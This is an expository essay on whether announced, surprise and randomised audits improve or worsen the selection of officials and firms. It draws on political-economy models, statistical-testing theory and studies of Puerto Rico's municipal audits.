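# Do Regulatory Audits Select for the Conduct They Are Meant to Deter?

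## What it means for an audit to select

Puerto Rico's independent comptroller audits the island's town governments in turn and publishes the findings. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found that towns whose report came out before an election had considerably less corruption and re-elected their mayors more often. At the next audit, however, these towns were no less corrupt than the others.

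In their reading, the reports helped voters choose politicians who were "responsive but corruptible", meaning that they held back while it was in their interest. If that is right, an audit programme can reduce theft this year while helping to keep in office the sort of person who will steal later. The same worry applies wherever outsiders check conduct and someone else acts on the result, as with factory inspections, certification of firms and, more recently, outside testing of companies' AI models before release.

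An *audit* here is an examination of the conduct or product of an official, firm or developer by someone else, with findings that others can act on. The last condition matters because a review whose findings are never shared may still frighten people, but it gives voters, regulators and customers no reason to replace anyone. A *pre-deployment audit* is an outside examination of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, before the developer releases the model.

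It also matters what the audited party knew when it chose how to behave. In an *announced audit*, it already knew the date or knew that an audit was certain. In a *surprise audit*, it did not foresee the audit. A team that gives a week's notice and then reads three years of old invoices is carrying out a surprise audit of the spending, since the money has already gone. An inspection that comes without warning, but always in the first week of March, is close to an announced audit. A *timely audit*, a term from the Puerto Rico studies, is one whose report appears before an election rather than after it, so voters can know the findings when they vote. In Puerto Rico, timely audits tended to be ones the mayor could foresee, because the comptroller's office works through the towns in a set order.

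An audit has two effects. The *discipline effect* is the change in the behaviour of people already in place because they expect someone to check. The *selection effect* is the change in who holds office or operates in the market. The distinction is old. In Federalist 57, quoted in the lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019), James Madison wrote that a constitution should first obtain wise and virtuous rulers (selection) and then take precautions for keeping them virtuous (discipline). Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter that first appeared in 1999, contrasted "selecting good types" with "sanctioning poor performance", and economists have mostly kept his division. For instance, Besley and Smart (2007), in *Fiscal restraints and voter welfare*, assign both roles to the political process.

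With enough data, researchers can estimate each effect. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) cites an estimate by Aruoba and co-authors for US governors between 1982 and 2012. Through discipline, the possibility of re-election raised the share of governors who exerted high effort in their first term by 13 percentage points. Through selection, the share of good governors rose by 8 percentage points between the first term and the second. The study uses voters' approval of a governor's work as a rough measure of effort, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for measuring governors' effort or quality.

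Discipline can also have more than one source. Avis and colleagues distinguish the fear of losing an election from the fear of prosecution or disgrace, which a mayor in his last permitted term can feel as strongly as any other mayor.

### Entry, exit and retention

Selection works through three routes, and an audit can improve matters on one while making them worse on another.

Entry is the easiest to overlook because it happens before the auditors have anyone to examine. Suppose a shop advertises for a cashier and mentions that the manager counts the till every night. Some would-be thieves will not apply. Some honest people may not apply either, because the count sounds like an accusation, while others will welcome it because it protects them from blame for a colleague's theft. The advertisement changes the *candidate pool*, meaning the people or firms from which replacements and new entrants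 come. The pool also matters for every later decision. For example, voters who remove a bad mayor gain only if the replacement is better.

Exit means leaving voluntarily. From 1999 to the end of 2006, New Zealand required drivers aged 80 and over to pass an on-road test every two years. Keall and Woodbury (2014), in *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers*, report that about 5 per cent of those who sought a licence failed, often after more than one attempt. They assume that a further group, of unknown size, never tried. Older drivers found the test very stressful and often gave it as their reason for handing in their licence. Unlike the drivers who failed, those who never took the test do not appear in the examiners' files. Presumably some of them were dangerous and others were competent but nervous. *Visual attention outperforms visual-perceptual parameters required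 by law*, a paper on screening drivers, lists several arguments against age-based assessment, including that it makes people stop driving too early.

A valid test may still have little effect on the population it screens. Among drivers who took the New Zealand test, each failure was associated with 33 per cent higher odds of a crash in the following two years. Yet Keall and Woodbury could find no change in casualties when the requirement came in or when it ended. Their explanation is that the rule directly affected few people, who probably drove less than average, so any benefit was too small to show in national figures.

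*Retention* is the decision by voters, a regulator or customers to keep an incumbent or replace it. Diners make this decision when they see a restaurant's hygiene grade and either come back or go elsewhere. The grade can mislead them in two ways. It may be a *false pass*, a result that approves something that should have failed, because the inspector did not look behind the freezer, where there were rats. Or the kitchen may have been spotless that day because the owner knew when the inspector was coming. The grade is then accurate for the day of the inspection, and it misleads diners only if they take it as a guide to the rest of the year.

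### Three claims in one question

People who suspect that audits select badly may have any of three things in mind:

- (a) audits keep in place people who behave only when watched;
- (b) audits favour those who are good at hiding misconduct;
- (c) audits drive away able or honest people who dislike scrutiny.

They are easy to run together, and they call for different evidence.

Claim (a) is about the *corruptible official*, who misuses office only when it is advantageous, whereas an honest one never does. To support it, one would follow the same officials across terms and find that they were clean when they expected a report before the election and corrupt when they did not. This would show only that corruptible officials exist and respond to audits. For the claim to hold, they must also make up a larger share of those who keep their jobs than they would under some other arrangement. Town-level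 figures like those from Puerto Rico are suggestive, but a town can go from clean to corrupt because it changed its mayor.

The person in claim (b) is a *concealer*, a party that can commit the misconduct without the audit finding it. A corruptible mayor who expects an audit stops stealing for a while, which saves the town money, but a concealer continues. Evidence for (b) therefore has to come from a second measure of misconduct that the audited party cannot manipulate. Olken used such a measure in *Monitoring Corruption*, his study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers independently estimated the price and quantity of everything that went into the roads, and he compared their totals with what the villages said they had spent. Claim (b) would have some support if parties with clean audits had large gaps of this kind and also outlasted their rivals.

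Avis and colleagues examined whether audits in Brazil teach mayors to hide corruption better, and their tests did not support it. Such learning would be discipline backfiring rather than selection, since the same person stays in office and changes only his methods. The selection claim is that mayors who already knew how to hide corruption are the ones who stay in office.

Claim (c) requires no misconduct, and people usually cite resignations as evidence for it. A recent example comes from Florida, though it involved compulsory disclosure rather than an audit. A 2023 state law required elected city officials to file a yearly form listing their assets, debts, sources of income and net worth, as state legislators, county commissioners and sheriffs already did. More than 125 municipal officials resigned in the months after the governor signed it, according to a court ruling reported by the news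 site FlaglerLive. WFSU's *Ethics professionals aren't worried about city officials resigning over new law* (2024) found that their letters gave reasons ranging from ill health to invasion of privacy. Ben Wilcox of the watchdog group Integrity Florida was not troubled by the resignations and said the purpose was to put the information in front of the public. WUFT's *Judge blocks Florida's municipal financial disclosure law* (2024) reported that a federal judge blocked the law in June 2024, holding that it probably violated the First Amendment.

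That count does not show what kind of people the 125 were. An honest councillor who values her privacy would write much the same resignation letter as a dishonest one with an undeclared property company. The count also leaves out how many officials quit in an ordinary year. Supporting (c) would require a measure of ability or honesty from before the scrutiny began, evidence that the leavers scored better on it than the stayers, and a comparison with places where the rules had not changed. It would also help to know about the replacements.

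Lagunes (2017) notes earlier warnings that surveillance can demoralise and distract officials and make them excessively cautious. This complaint is related but does not belong under (c). An official who stays but stops taking decisions has responded to discipline, and the public is worse off. Selection occurs only if such people leave or never apply.

A fall in recorded misconduct, the figure audit offices are most likely to have, cannot show whether any of the three claims is true, because the record could fall by just as much if all three were false. Recorded misconduct depends on both how much takes place and how much of it auditors find. It drops if corruptible officials hold back, if voters replace thieves with honest people, if thieves get better at hiding, or if there is less money to steal. Avis and colleagues checked whether Brazil's federal government had cut its transfers after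 audits, and found no support for that either.

### Worse than which alternative?

Whether an audit selects badly also depends on the alternative it is compared with, which could be no audit or a surprise audit. Suppose some mayors are honest, some always steal, and some steal only in years when they expect no audit. Without an audit, voters have only rumours and visible signs such as potholes to judge by, and both kinds of thief have a fair chance of staying in office. An announced audit exposes the mayors who always steal, but it clears those who stop for the audit year along with the honest ones. A surprise audit catches both kinds of thief because it covers a year in which the mayors expected no audit. The announced audit therefore leaves a worse set of mayors than a surprise audit would, but a better set than no audit.

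The first comparison matters to someone choosing between fixed and random inspections, and the second to a legislature deciding whether to fund an audit office. It would be a mistake to close the office because surprise visits would have sorted people better. Conduct during the audited term also matters. An announced audit can prevent theft in the term it covers, but a true surprise cannot, because nobody expects it. A programme of surprise audits will still deter people once they learn that it exists and take the risk into account.

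The ranking in the example is not guaranteed. Without an audit, careful thieves would have stolen freely, and the unfinished roads might have given them away. If an announced audit makes everyone behave well for a term, voters lose that clue. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) makes a related point about effort and ability. When hard work can substitute for talent, stronger incentives to work make it harder for voters to tell who is talented, and voters can end up worse off. When each makes the other more productive, stronger incentives make results more revealing. *Corrupt Voting* (Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita, 2025) shows that better information about corruption does not always benefit the electorate. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) describes conditions under which opportunists never fully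 reform, but replacement at elections still produces good results in the long run.

### Natural experiments and randomised audits

These effects are all hard to measure because auditors tend to go where they suspect trouble. A simple comparison of audited and unaudited towns therefore mostly shows where the trouble was before the audits. Researchers have two main ways around this problem.

In a *natural experiment*, some circumstance that the researchers did not arrange decides who gets audited, or when, for reasons unrelated to how the parties behave. For example, a fixed rota may determine whether a town is audited before or after an election, regardless of who its mayor is. The weak point is the assumption that the timing is unrelated to the mayor, which the researchers have to defend, perhaps by showing that the two groups of towns were similar beforehand.

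In a *randomised audit*, a lottery chooses who is audited. This makes the audited and unaudited groups alike on average, in unmeasured ways as well as measured ones, so any later difference larger than chance would produce was caused by the audit. Brazil's federal government has selected municipalities for audit by lottery since 2003. Avis and colleagues could therefore compare municipalities under their first audit with those that had been audited before, when both had the same odds of being drawn.

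Audits can be assigned at random and still be announced in advance. In an experiment in Indonesia, Olken told randomly chosen villages that their chance of a government audit had gone from 4 per cent to 100 per cent, and missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. Because the villagers knew the audit was certain, the result measures discipline.

A lottery by itself does not separate discipline from selection either. Another version of *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* explains that it would if mayors could serve only two terms and knew the exact odds of an audit. A past audit would then teach them nothing about the risk, so any effect on corruption in the following term would have to come from a change in who was mayor. But Brazilian mayors do not know the odds of future audits. A mayor who has just been audited may conclude that another audit is more likely, and steal less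 for that reason. To distinguish this response from the effect of a change of mayor, a researcher needs to know who left and who stayed, or needs a model of what each would have done.

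## What the models predict

Besley and Smart built such a model, in which voters see only part of what a politician has done and must guess the rest. It covers two terms of office with an election between them. The LSE lecture slides *Political Agency and Public Finance* give the model in symbols, and some invented numbers make it easier to follow.

### A thief with an election ahead

Suppose a mayor's job is to build schools. A school costs 6 in a cheap year and 8 in an expensive one, and the mayor knows which kind of year it is but the voters do not. Voters and good mayors both want 15 schools in a cheap year, costing 90, and 10 in an expensive year, costing 80. A bad mayor wants money. The town can raise at most 100 in taxes, and a mayor who builds nothing can pocket all of it. At the end of the term, the voters see how many schools there are and how much the town has spent. They then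 choose between the mayor and a challenger from the same candidate pool.

In his second term a bad mayor faces no further election and takes the full 100. In his first term he may do better by stealing less and winning re-election. If building costs are low that year, he can build 10 schools for 60, report that they cost 80 and keep the other 20. To voters he looks like a good mayor in a year when costs are high. Suppose money next term is worth nine tenths as much to him as money now. Skimming 20 and staying in office is worth 20 plus 90, or 110, while taking everything and losing the election is worth 100, so he skims. More generally, he limits his theft to what he can hide when h + βS ≥ S, where h is the amount he can hide, S is the most he can take in a term and β is the weight he gives to the next term.

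In an expensive year, ten schools actually cost 80, so he can look good only by stealing nothing. That is worth only 90 to him, so he takes the 100 and loses his job. For the same reason, he would never stay honest in a cheap year just to keep his job, which becomes important once there are auditors.

Voters keep the mayor if, given what they have seen, he is at least as likely to be good as the challenger. Suppose 100 towns have 40 good mayors and 60 bad ones, and each town has a 60 per cent chance of an expensive year. Voters in 48 towns will then see ten schools at a cost of 80: 24 with a good mayor in an expensive year and 24 with a bad mayor in a cheap one. Half of these mayors are good, compared with 40 per cent of the candidate pool, so voters are right to re-elect them all, even though 24 of them have stolen money.

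In this outcome, which economists call *pooling*, bad mayors copy good ones closely enough that voters treat them alike. Pooling breaks down when expensive years are too rare. If the chance of an expensive year is 40 per cent, only 16 good mayors and as many as 36 bad ones would deliver ten schools for 80, and voters who saw that result would prefer a challenger. The outcome is then a mixture in which a third of the bad mayors with a cheap year give up on re-election and take everything, and voters usually, but not always, re-elect a mayor who delivers ten schools for 80. If h is too small to be worth waiting for, every bad mayor takes everything immediately and voters can identify all of them, an outcome called *separation*.

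Voters are often better off without separation. A bad mayor who skims takes 20 this term and 100 next term, 120 in all. One who takes everything gets 100 this term, and voters then replace him with someone who has a 60 per cent chance of being bad and so takes an expected 60 next term. That makes 160, so the town loses 40 less with the mayor who skims. It would lose less with the one who takes everything only if more than 80 per cent of candidates were good.

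In the notation of the slides, restraint by bad politicians helps voters when Δ > βπΣ. Here Δ is what voters gain this term when a bad politician holds back, Σ is what they gain next term from having a good politician instead of a bad one, and π is the share of good candidates. The result depends mainly on the assumption about π, because when π is small, a bad politician who is voted out is usually replaced by another bad one.

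The LSE slides also show that voters can be worse off with a few good politicians than with none, because wanting to select good politicians makes it harder to discipline bad ones. If every politician were bad and everyone knew it, voters would lose nothing by promising to re-elect anyone who took no more than a set amount. In the example that amount is 10, and every mayor would take exactly 10 in his first term. With a few good candidates, the promise is no longer believable, because a mayor who has taken 10 has shown that he is bad, while the challenger might be good.

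### What an audit changes

Now suppose that voters may learn before the election what a school really cost, for example from a timely audit. The mayor must decide how much to steal before he knows whether they will, knowing only the probability p that they do. Skimming is then worth 20 + (1 − p) × 90 to him. If p exceeds one ninth, this is less than the 100 he would get by taking everything, so a mayor who would otherwise have taken 20 takes it all.

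The audit makes conduct worse but selection better. Without it, voters in the 100 towns vote out the 36 bad mayors who had an expensive year, and about 54 of the second-term mayors are good. With it, they vote out all 60 bad mayors, and 64 of the second-term mayors are good. Total theft over the two terms still rises, from 8,640 to 9,600. Besley and Smart show more generally that such information helps voters only if it improves selection more than it weakens discipline, which again requires a good candidate pool.

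Comparing a town with its neighbour can do similar damage. If the neighbouring mayor built more for his money, voters will suspect that costs were low at home too, and skimming becomes riskier. In the slides, voters lose from these comparisons when politicians have poor reputations. The only transparency that always helps voters is information about candidates' past records that raises the share of good candidates before anyone takes office.

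This is the opposite of the usual worry about audits, that they make bad officials look good. It follows from the assumption that a mayor fears only losing the election, which leaves out the fear of prosecution, Avis and colleagues' other source of discipline. Suppose instead that the mayor knows an audit is certain, and that a mayor caught stealing is fined as well as losing office. Taking everything is now worth 100 minus the fine, skimming is worth 20 minus the fine, and an honest term is still worth 90, so any fine above 10 makes the bad mayor behave honestly.

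Nobody then steals in the first term, so voters cannot tell the 60 bad mayors from the 40 good ones. If voters re-elect everybody, theft in the second term comes to 6,000, which is less than either of the earlier totals even though this case leaves the worst set of mayors in office. Bobonis and colleagues' interpretation of Puerto Rico, in which mayors behave while it is in their interest, fits this case rather than the one in which mayors respond to an audit by stealing what they can.

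A cap on town spending has a similar effect to the fine. It reduces what a bad mayor could take immediately, so he has more reason to wait, which makes him harder to tell from a good mayor. In the slides, the cap helps voters when good politicians are scarce, because voters then have little to lose from poorer selection.

*Debt Ceilings With Fiscal Intransparency and Imperfect Electoral Accountability* (Sloof, Beetsma and Steinweg, 2026) changes one feature of Besley and Smart's model and reaches a different result. It makes tax revenue uncertain instead of the cost of public services. A selfish politician can then escape notice either by copying exactly what a good politician would do in the same conditions or by pretending that a good year was a bad one. Better information stops him from misrepresenting the year, so he switches to exact copying. His overall chance of escaping notice stays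 the same, and so does voters' welfare. Better information helps only when it makes possible an enforceable debt limit that varies with the state of the economy.

So the same extra information can worsen conduct, improve it or leave it unchanged, depending on what else a bad official could do. To predict the effect of a particular audit, one would have to know whether an official who steals risks more than his job, and whether he has another way to pass as honest that the auditors cannot expose.

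### A hundred officials

How much a worse set of incumbents matters also depends on what happens in later terms. Suppose there are 100 officials, of whom 40 are honest and 60 corruptible, and those who steal do so once per term. Voters replace anyone they know to have stolen, and replacements come from a pool with the same 40–60 split. Nobody audits the next term, so every corruptible official then in office steals.

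If the audit is announced, 45 of the 60 corruptible officials refrain from stealing, and the auditors catch the 15 who steal. If the audit is a surprise, all 60 steal and the auditors catch them all. If there is no audit, all 60 steal and scandals expose half of them.

| | Thefts this term | Officials replaced | Honest officials next term | Thefts next term | Thefts over both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
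| Announced audit | 15 | 15 | 46 | 54 | 69 |
| Surprise audit | 60 | 60 | 64 | 36 | 96 |
| No audit | 60 | 30 | 52 | 48 | 108 |

The announced audit results in the fewest thefts but leaves the worst incumbents in office. After an announced audit, 85 officials have clean reports, and 40 of them, or 47 per cent, are honest. Voters are right to keep all 85, because only 40 per cent of replacements from the pool would be honest. After a surprise audit, however, everyone with a clean report is honest.

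If the groups then stayed the same, with no more audits or replacements, the surprise audit would have a lower total of thefts than the announced audit from the third later term on. It starts with 45 more thefts, but its group commits 18 fewer each term. Having no audit would also lead to a lower total than the announced audit, but only from the eighth later term on, and most of these people would have left office by then.

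The catching up depends on two assumptions. One is that the audits stop, because the harm from an announced audit comes in the terms it does not cover. If another audit were announced for the next term and three quarters of the corruptible officials again refrained from stealing, there would be about 14 thefts in that term instead of 54, and it would hardly matter who the incumbents were.

The candidate pool also matters. If only 10 in 100 replacements were honest, the surprise audit would leave 46 honest officials and the announced audit about 42. The surprise audit would lead to only 4.5 fewer thefts a term, and would need ten later terms to catch up with the announced audit. Besley and Smart make a similar point about π. This also suggests that where few candidates are honest, deterring present officials should take priority over exposing them.

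Whether an announced audit leaves worse incumbents than no audit depends on how many corruptible officials scandals expose. The audit removes the quarter of corruptible officials who steal anyway, while scandals remove half of all corruptible officials. If scandals exposed fewer than a quarter, the announced audit would leave better incumbents. An announced audit may therefore worsen the selection of officials in a town with an active newspaper, but not in a town where nobody is looking for corruption.

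### Officials who can hide

If the 60 corruptible officials are 40 ordinary ones and 20 concealers, with 40 honest officials as before, a surprise audit catches all the ordinary ones and none of the concealers. Voters replace the 40 who were caught with 16 honest officials, 16 ordinary corruptible ones and 8 concealers. The next term therefore has 56 honest officials, 16 ordinary corruptible ones and 28 concealers.

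Honest officials and concealers both increase in number, because both had clean reports. On balance the audit has helped, since the number of thieves has fallen from 60 to 44. But nearly two thirds of the remaining thieves can escape an audit, compared with one third before.

Repeated surprise audits of the same kind would make the audit office's figures look steadily better. Auditors would find 40 thefts in the first round, 16 in the second and about 6 in the third. Actual thefts would fall from 60 to 44 to about 38 before settling near 33, all by concealers. An office that judged itself by its findings would conclude that it had nearly eliminated corruption, even though a third of officials were still stealing.

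An announced audit sorts officials less in both directions. If three quarters of the ordinary corruptible officials refrain, the auditors catch 10, and the next term has 44 honest officials, 34 ordinary ones and 22 concealers. The two claims about selection therefore point to different designs. Surprise audits do less to favour people who behave only when watched, but more to favour people who hide well if the auditors cannot find what concealers do.

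The result assumes that auditors catch no concealers. Catching some would help, but auditors would have to catch half of them just to keep their number at 20, because some of the replacements for the ordinary thieves are concealers too. The example also assumes that the ability to hide is fixed. An ordinary thief who could learn it would have a reason to do so, and voters who understood all this would trust a clean report less.

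### Tests that decide who applies

Everyone in these examples was already in office when the auditors came, but a regulator who tests products before they go on sale also affects which sellers submit them. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, showed that a simple pass mark can deter every seller who knows his product is bad from submitting it.

Suppose a trial costs the seller 10 and approval is worth 300. A bad product sometimes passes by luck. If the false-pass rate is 5 per cent, the seller of a bad product expects to gain 5 per cent of 300, or 15. This is more than the trial costs, so he applies. At 3 per cent he expects only 9, so he does not apply. He applies only when the false-pass rate is higher than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, here 10/300, or about 3.3 per cent.

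Cutting the pass rate for bad products from 5 to 3 per cent eliminates false passes, because sellers of bad products stop applying. If they had all kept applying, false passes would have fallen by only two fifths. The seller of a good product that passes 80 per cent of the time expects 240 and still applies.

The regulator therefore cannot judge the standard by the applications it receives. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, an earlier version of the argument, notes that the sellers whom a standard deters are completely hidden from the regulator. At 3 per cent, the regulator would see almost only good products. It might reasonably question the need for such a strict standard and relax it to 5 per cent, and the bad sellers would then apply.

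*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and wrongly passes an ineffective drug 5 per cent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so every approved drug is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial is just as accurate as before. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5 per cent would again deter companies with ineffective drugs.

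Bates and colleagues applied the same calculation to three simplified versions of the standards used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assumed that the final trials cost a total of $50 million and worked out what a company could expect from entering a drug it knew to be a placebo.

| What the company needs for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Approval worth $10bn | Approval worth $100bn |
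|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45m | about $0 | +$450m |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The standard in the bottom row is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. The FDA does not follow a formula. Published estimates of trial costs run from about $20 million to more than $300 million, and Bates and colleagues chose a fairly low figure, reasoning that a company hoping for a lucky result would run a cheap trial. The table is best read as a warning about what loosening the standard could do for the most profitable drugs.

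Tetenov's own estimate is much more lenient. For an average late-stage trial, he estimates that a false-pass rate of around 15 per cent, well above the usual 5, is just low enough to deter bad sellers. His figure differs from those in the table because it implies that approval is worth about seven times what the trial costs, whereas the table uses values between 20 and 2,000 times the cost. A single standard for every product will therefore be stricter than necessary where profits are modest, so some good products will fail for no benefit, and it will attract sellers who know their products don't work where profits are enormous.

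One remedy is to let the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. In Bates and colleagues' scheme, the regulator caps the seller's profit, and the seller may choose any schedule of caps that pays a bad product no more on average than the trial costs. If the trial costs 10, the seller could choose a cap of 100 for a result that a bad product would achieve one time in ten, or a cap of 300 for a result it would achieve one time in thirty. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of sellers, and wants to guard against the worst mix, should offer only schedules of this kind. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive experiments and still requires both sides to agree on the cost and the reward before there are any data.

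Tetenov shows that if a regulator believes some potential sellers have good products, its best standard is somewhat looser than the one that deters every bad seller. It accepts a few bad products in order to approve more good ones. As the regulator becomes more pessimistic about the pool of sellers, its best standard approaches the fully deterrent one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also models a regulator that weighs wrong approvals against wrong rejections while sellers decide whether to take part.

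### What a seller knows

The filter works because sellers know more than the regulator does, so it weakens when they do not. In one of Tetenov's examples, a seller thinks his product has a 90 per cent chance of being harmful and a 10 per cent chance of being good. He would gain a great deal from approval if the product is good and nothing if it is harmful, so the trial is worth running for him, even though the regulator can expect to lose by allowing it. Tetenov finds that the filter still works for uncertain sellers under certain conditions, chiefly that the seller's gain does not rise faster and faster with the product's quality. Markets with a few huge winners would tend to violate that condition.

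Sellers with good products may stay away too. If approval were worth only 12 and the trial cost 10, a good product with an 80 per cent chance of passing would bring in 9.6 on average, and its seller would not apply. The reason would be the small market, not misconduct or a dislike of scrutiny. Caution has a similar effect. Bates and colleagues show that the right standard still deters sellers who dislike risk from entering bad products, but that some with good products may drop out as well. This is close to the claim that audits drive away honest people, except that the reasons are cost and risk rather than wounded pride. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which studies such sellers in detail, adds that a regulator who does not know what sellers believe can estimate its share of false approvals only if their decisions to apply reveal something about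 their products.

Bates and colleagues also assume that the seller can't secretly affect the result of the trial, which is a large assumption when studying concealers. A seller decides whether to apply based on his own chance of passing, not the average chance for bad products. Suppose a few sellers know how to make a bad product look good and pass 20 per cent of the time at the old standard. If the stricter standard reduces this to 12 per cent, they still expect 36 from a trial that costs 10, so they keep applying. The stricter standard reduces the number of bad applications by deterring ordinary sellers of bad products, but the remaining bad applications all come from sellers who know how to make a bad product look good.

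### When to announce an inspection

A pass mark deters people only if they know what it is. It is less clear whether an inspector should also tell them where or when he will look. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) started from the complaint that teachers who know what is in an exam will teach only that. He compared the exam to a police patrol on a road where drivers want to speed.

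Suppose the road is ten miles long, the police can watch one mile of it, and the fine is 100. If they keep the location secret, the expected fine is 10 for each mile of speeding, so a driver who gains 5 a mile from speeding will obey the limit along the whole road. If they announce the location, he will obey for one mile and speed for the other nine, so secrecy deters him much better.

A driver in more of a hurry gains 20 a mile from speeding. That is more than the expected fine of 10, so he speeds the whole way if the patrol's location is secret. If the police announce which mile they are patrolling, he slows down for that mile, where speeding would bring a certain fine of 100.

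Lazear concludes that schools should concentrate incentives on those who find it hard to comply. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover. They will learn that material, but would give up if they could be tested on anything. For students who learn easily, the same reasoning favours not announcing what the test will cover.

Announcement works better than secrecy when the penalty is too small to deter anyone if spread out but large enough if concentrated. The choice is harder when people gain different amounts from misbehaving. On the ten-mile road, secrecy is better if more than one driver in ten gains only 5, because secrecy makes each of those drivers obey for all ten miles.

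An inspector can also concentrate the threat in time. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that short, random periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and they find support in traffic data from the Belgian police. Suppose the police watch two miles of the same road on half the days, chosen at random, and none on the others. Drivers know each morning whether it is a patrol day, but not which two miles are watched. The expected fine on a patrol day is 20 a mile, just enough to deter the driver in a hurry from speeding. He now obeys the limit on half of all days, for the same amount of police time.

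These comparisons concern deterrence and assume the same drivers are on the road the next day. If the police could also take away licences, the secret patrol would have another advantage, because it would catch the driver in a hurry on his first trip. The announced patrol would see him driving at the legal speed and could not tell which kind of driver he was.

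## A fixed audit calendar in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico's mayors face something like Lazear's announced patrol. The Office of the Comptroller has audited the island's 78 town governments since 1953, in an order set in the 1950s. When it reaches the end of the list, it starts again at the top, so mayors can predict when they will be audited.

The law calls for an audit every second fiscal year, but the office lacks the resources for that. Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023), in *Norms of Corruption in Politicians’ Malfeasance*, put the usual gap at three to six years. In each audit, about ten auditors examine the town's accounts, check that the roads and buildings it paid for exist, and interview officials and residents. The town sees a preliminary report and can dispute it. The office then publishes the final version, presents it to the press and can refer findings to Puerto Rico's Department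 of Justice. Auditors may not audit the town where they live, and the comptroller serves a ten-year term, which makes it harder for a governor to pressure him.

Mayors serve four-year terms and can run for re-election any number of times, so almost all of them have another election to think about while they spend the town's money.

### Before the election or after it

Election dates are fixed too, so a mayor has little control over whether the report on his town comes out before or after the vote. The researchers call a report timely if it appeared in the two years before an election and untimely if it appeared in the two years after. A town could have a timely report at one election and an untimely one at the next.

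Their regressions essentially compare each town with itself. They test whether a town's report contains fewer findings of corruption when it is timely, after allowing for the town's usual number and the number usual across all towns around that election. They also adjust for the number of reports, the mayor's party, whether he belongs to the governor's party, his previous vote share and his time in office.

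Towns with timely and untimely reports were mostly alike in other ways. In a conference draft of the 2016 article, which used audits from 1987 to 2005, both groups averaged about 1.6 corrupt findings per report in earlier audits. The comptroller's office did not rush out reports in the last months before an election or time them to target the governor's opponents. The 2023 study, which used audits up to 2014, found similar winning margins in the two groups, though mayors with timely reports had served slightly longer.

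Every town is on the audit calendar, so the comparison includes no unaudited towns. A mayor whose report was not released shortly before an election was still audited and could still go to prison for what the auditors found, but voters did not read about it just before voting. The studies therefore measure the effect that an approaching election adds to an audit. They cannot show how much mayors would steal without a comptroller.

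### What counted as corruption

The comptroller's office lists irregularities but does not label any of them corrupt, so the researchers classified them. They counted an irregularity as corruption if a municipal employee got a personal financial or political benefit from it. This included bribes and the use of town employees in a mayor's campaign, but not bad bookkeeping, unless it covered up something corrupt. Three research assistants trained until their coding agreed closely, then coded the reports, and a fourth checked for errors.

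Many of the cases are ordinary. In 1997 the town of Maunabo split about $138,000 of road work into four contracts, which avoided the public auction that the law required above $40,000. Toa Baja illegally hired 22 relatives of its mayor and 11 relatives of assembly members, many of them unqualified for their jobs.

Others involved far more money. After Hurricane Georges in 1998, Maricao's contractor billed the town for clearing 155,157 cubic yards of debris but had collected only 50,157, an overcharge of about $2.9 million. The auditors found a similar but smaller overcharge in Hormigueros, where a court later convicted the mayor of taking $100,000 from the contractor. The report on Maricao came out in 2001, the year after an election, and the town's mayor won again in 2004.

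A large town can have several reports in one round of audits, so the researchers divided the number of corrupt findings by the number of reports. They also kept separate counts of findings against mayors and vice-mayors and of findings serious enough for the office to refer to the Department of Justice.

### The fall before elections

In their conference draft, Bobonis and colleagues estimated that corrupt findings fell before elections by 1.43 per report, or 66 per cent. Findings against mayors and vice-mayors fell by 67 per cent, and findings referred to the Department of Justice by 66 per cent. The 2023 study added nine more years of audits and found almost the same declines, with 1.34 fewer corrupt findings per report, or 67 per cent, and 70 per cent fewer against mayors and vice-mayors.

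These effects are very large, and there are a few reasons to think they may be somewhat overstated. One is that findings are divided by the number of reports. In the 2023 data, towns in the timely group averaged 2.28 reports per audit and the others averaged 1.49. Multiplying these by the average findings per report gives roughly 1.5 corrupt findings per audit in the timely group and 3.0 in the others, a fall of half rather than two thirds. The regressions adjust for the number of reports, but it would be reassuring to see the totals.

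The imbalance probably comes from how the conference draft sorted towns. If a town had reports both before and after an election, the researchers put it in the timely group and ignored the later reports. A town with many reports is more likely to have at least one before the election. If the office tends to publish its simpler reports first, the sorting would also leave some of the worst findings out of the timely group.

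A very corrupt town may also take longer to audit. Suppose a damning report was due in September but came out the following March because there was so much to investigate. It would count as untimely, and timely reports would look cleaner even if no mayor had changed his behaviour. The researchers cannot test this directly because they know when each report came out but not when the office had planned to publish it. The two groups were similar in earlier audits, but that does not rule out this explanation, because corruption found in the current audit would cause the delay.

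The audited periods also only partly match mayors' terms. In the 2023 data, a timely report covered spending from, on average, 6.5 years to 1.5 years before the election. Since a term lasts four years, about half of that period belongs to the previous term, perhaps under a different mayor. It is hard to see how restraint in the current term alone could remove two thirds of the corruption in the whole period. However, the conference draft's results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the dates and length of the audited period.

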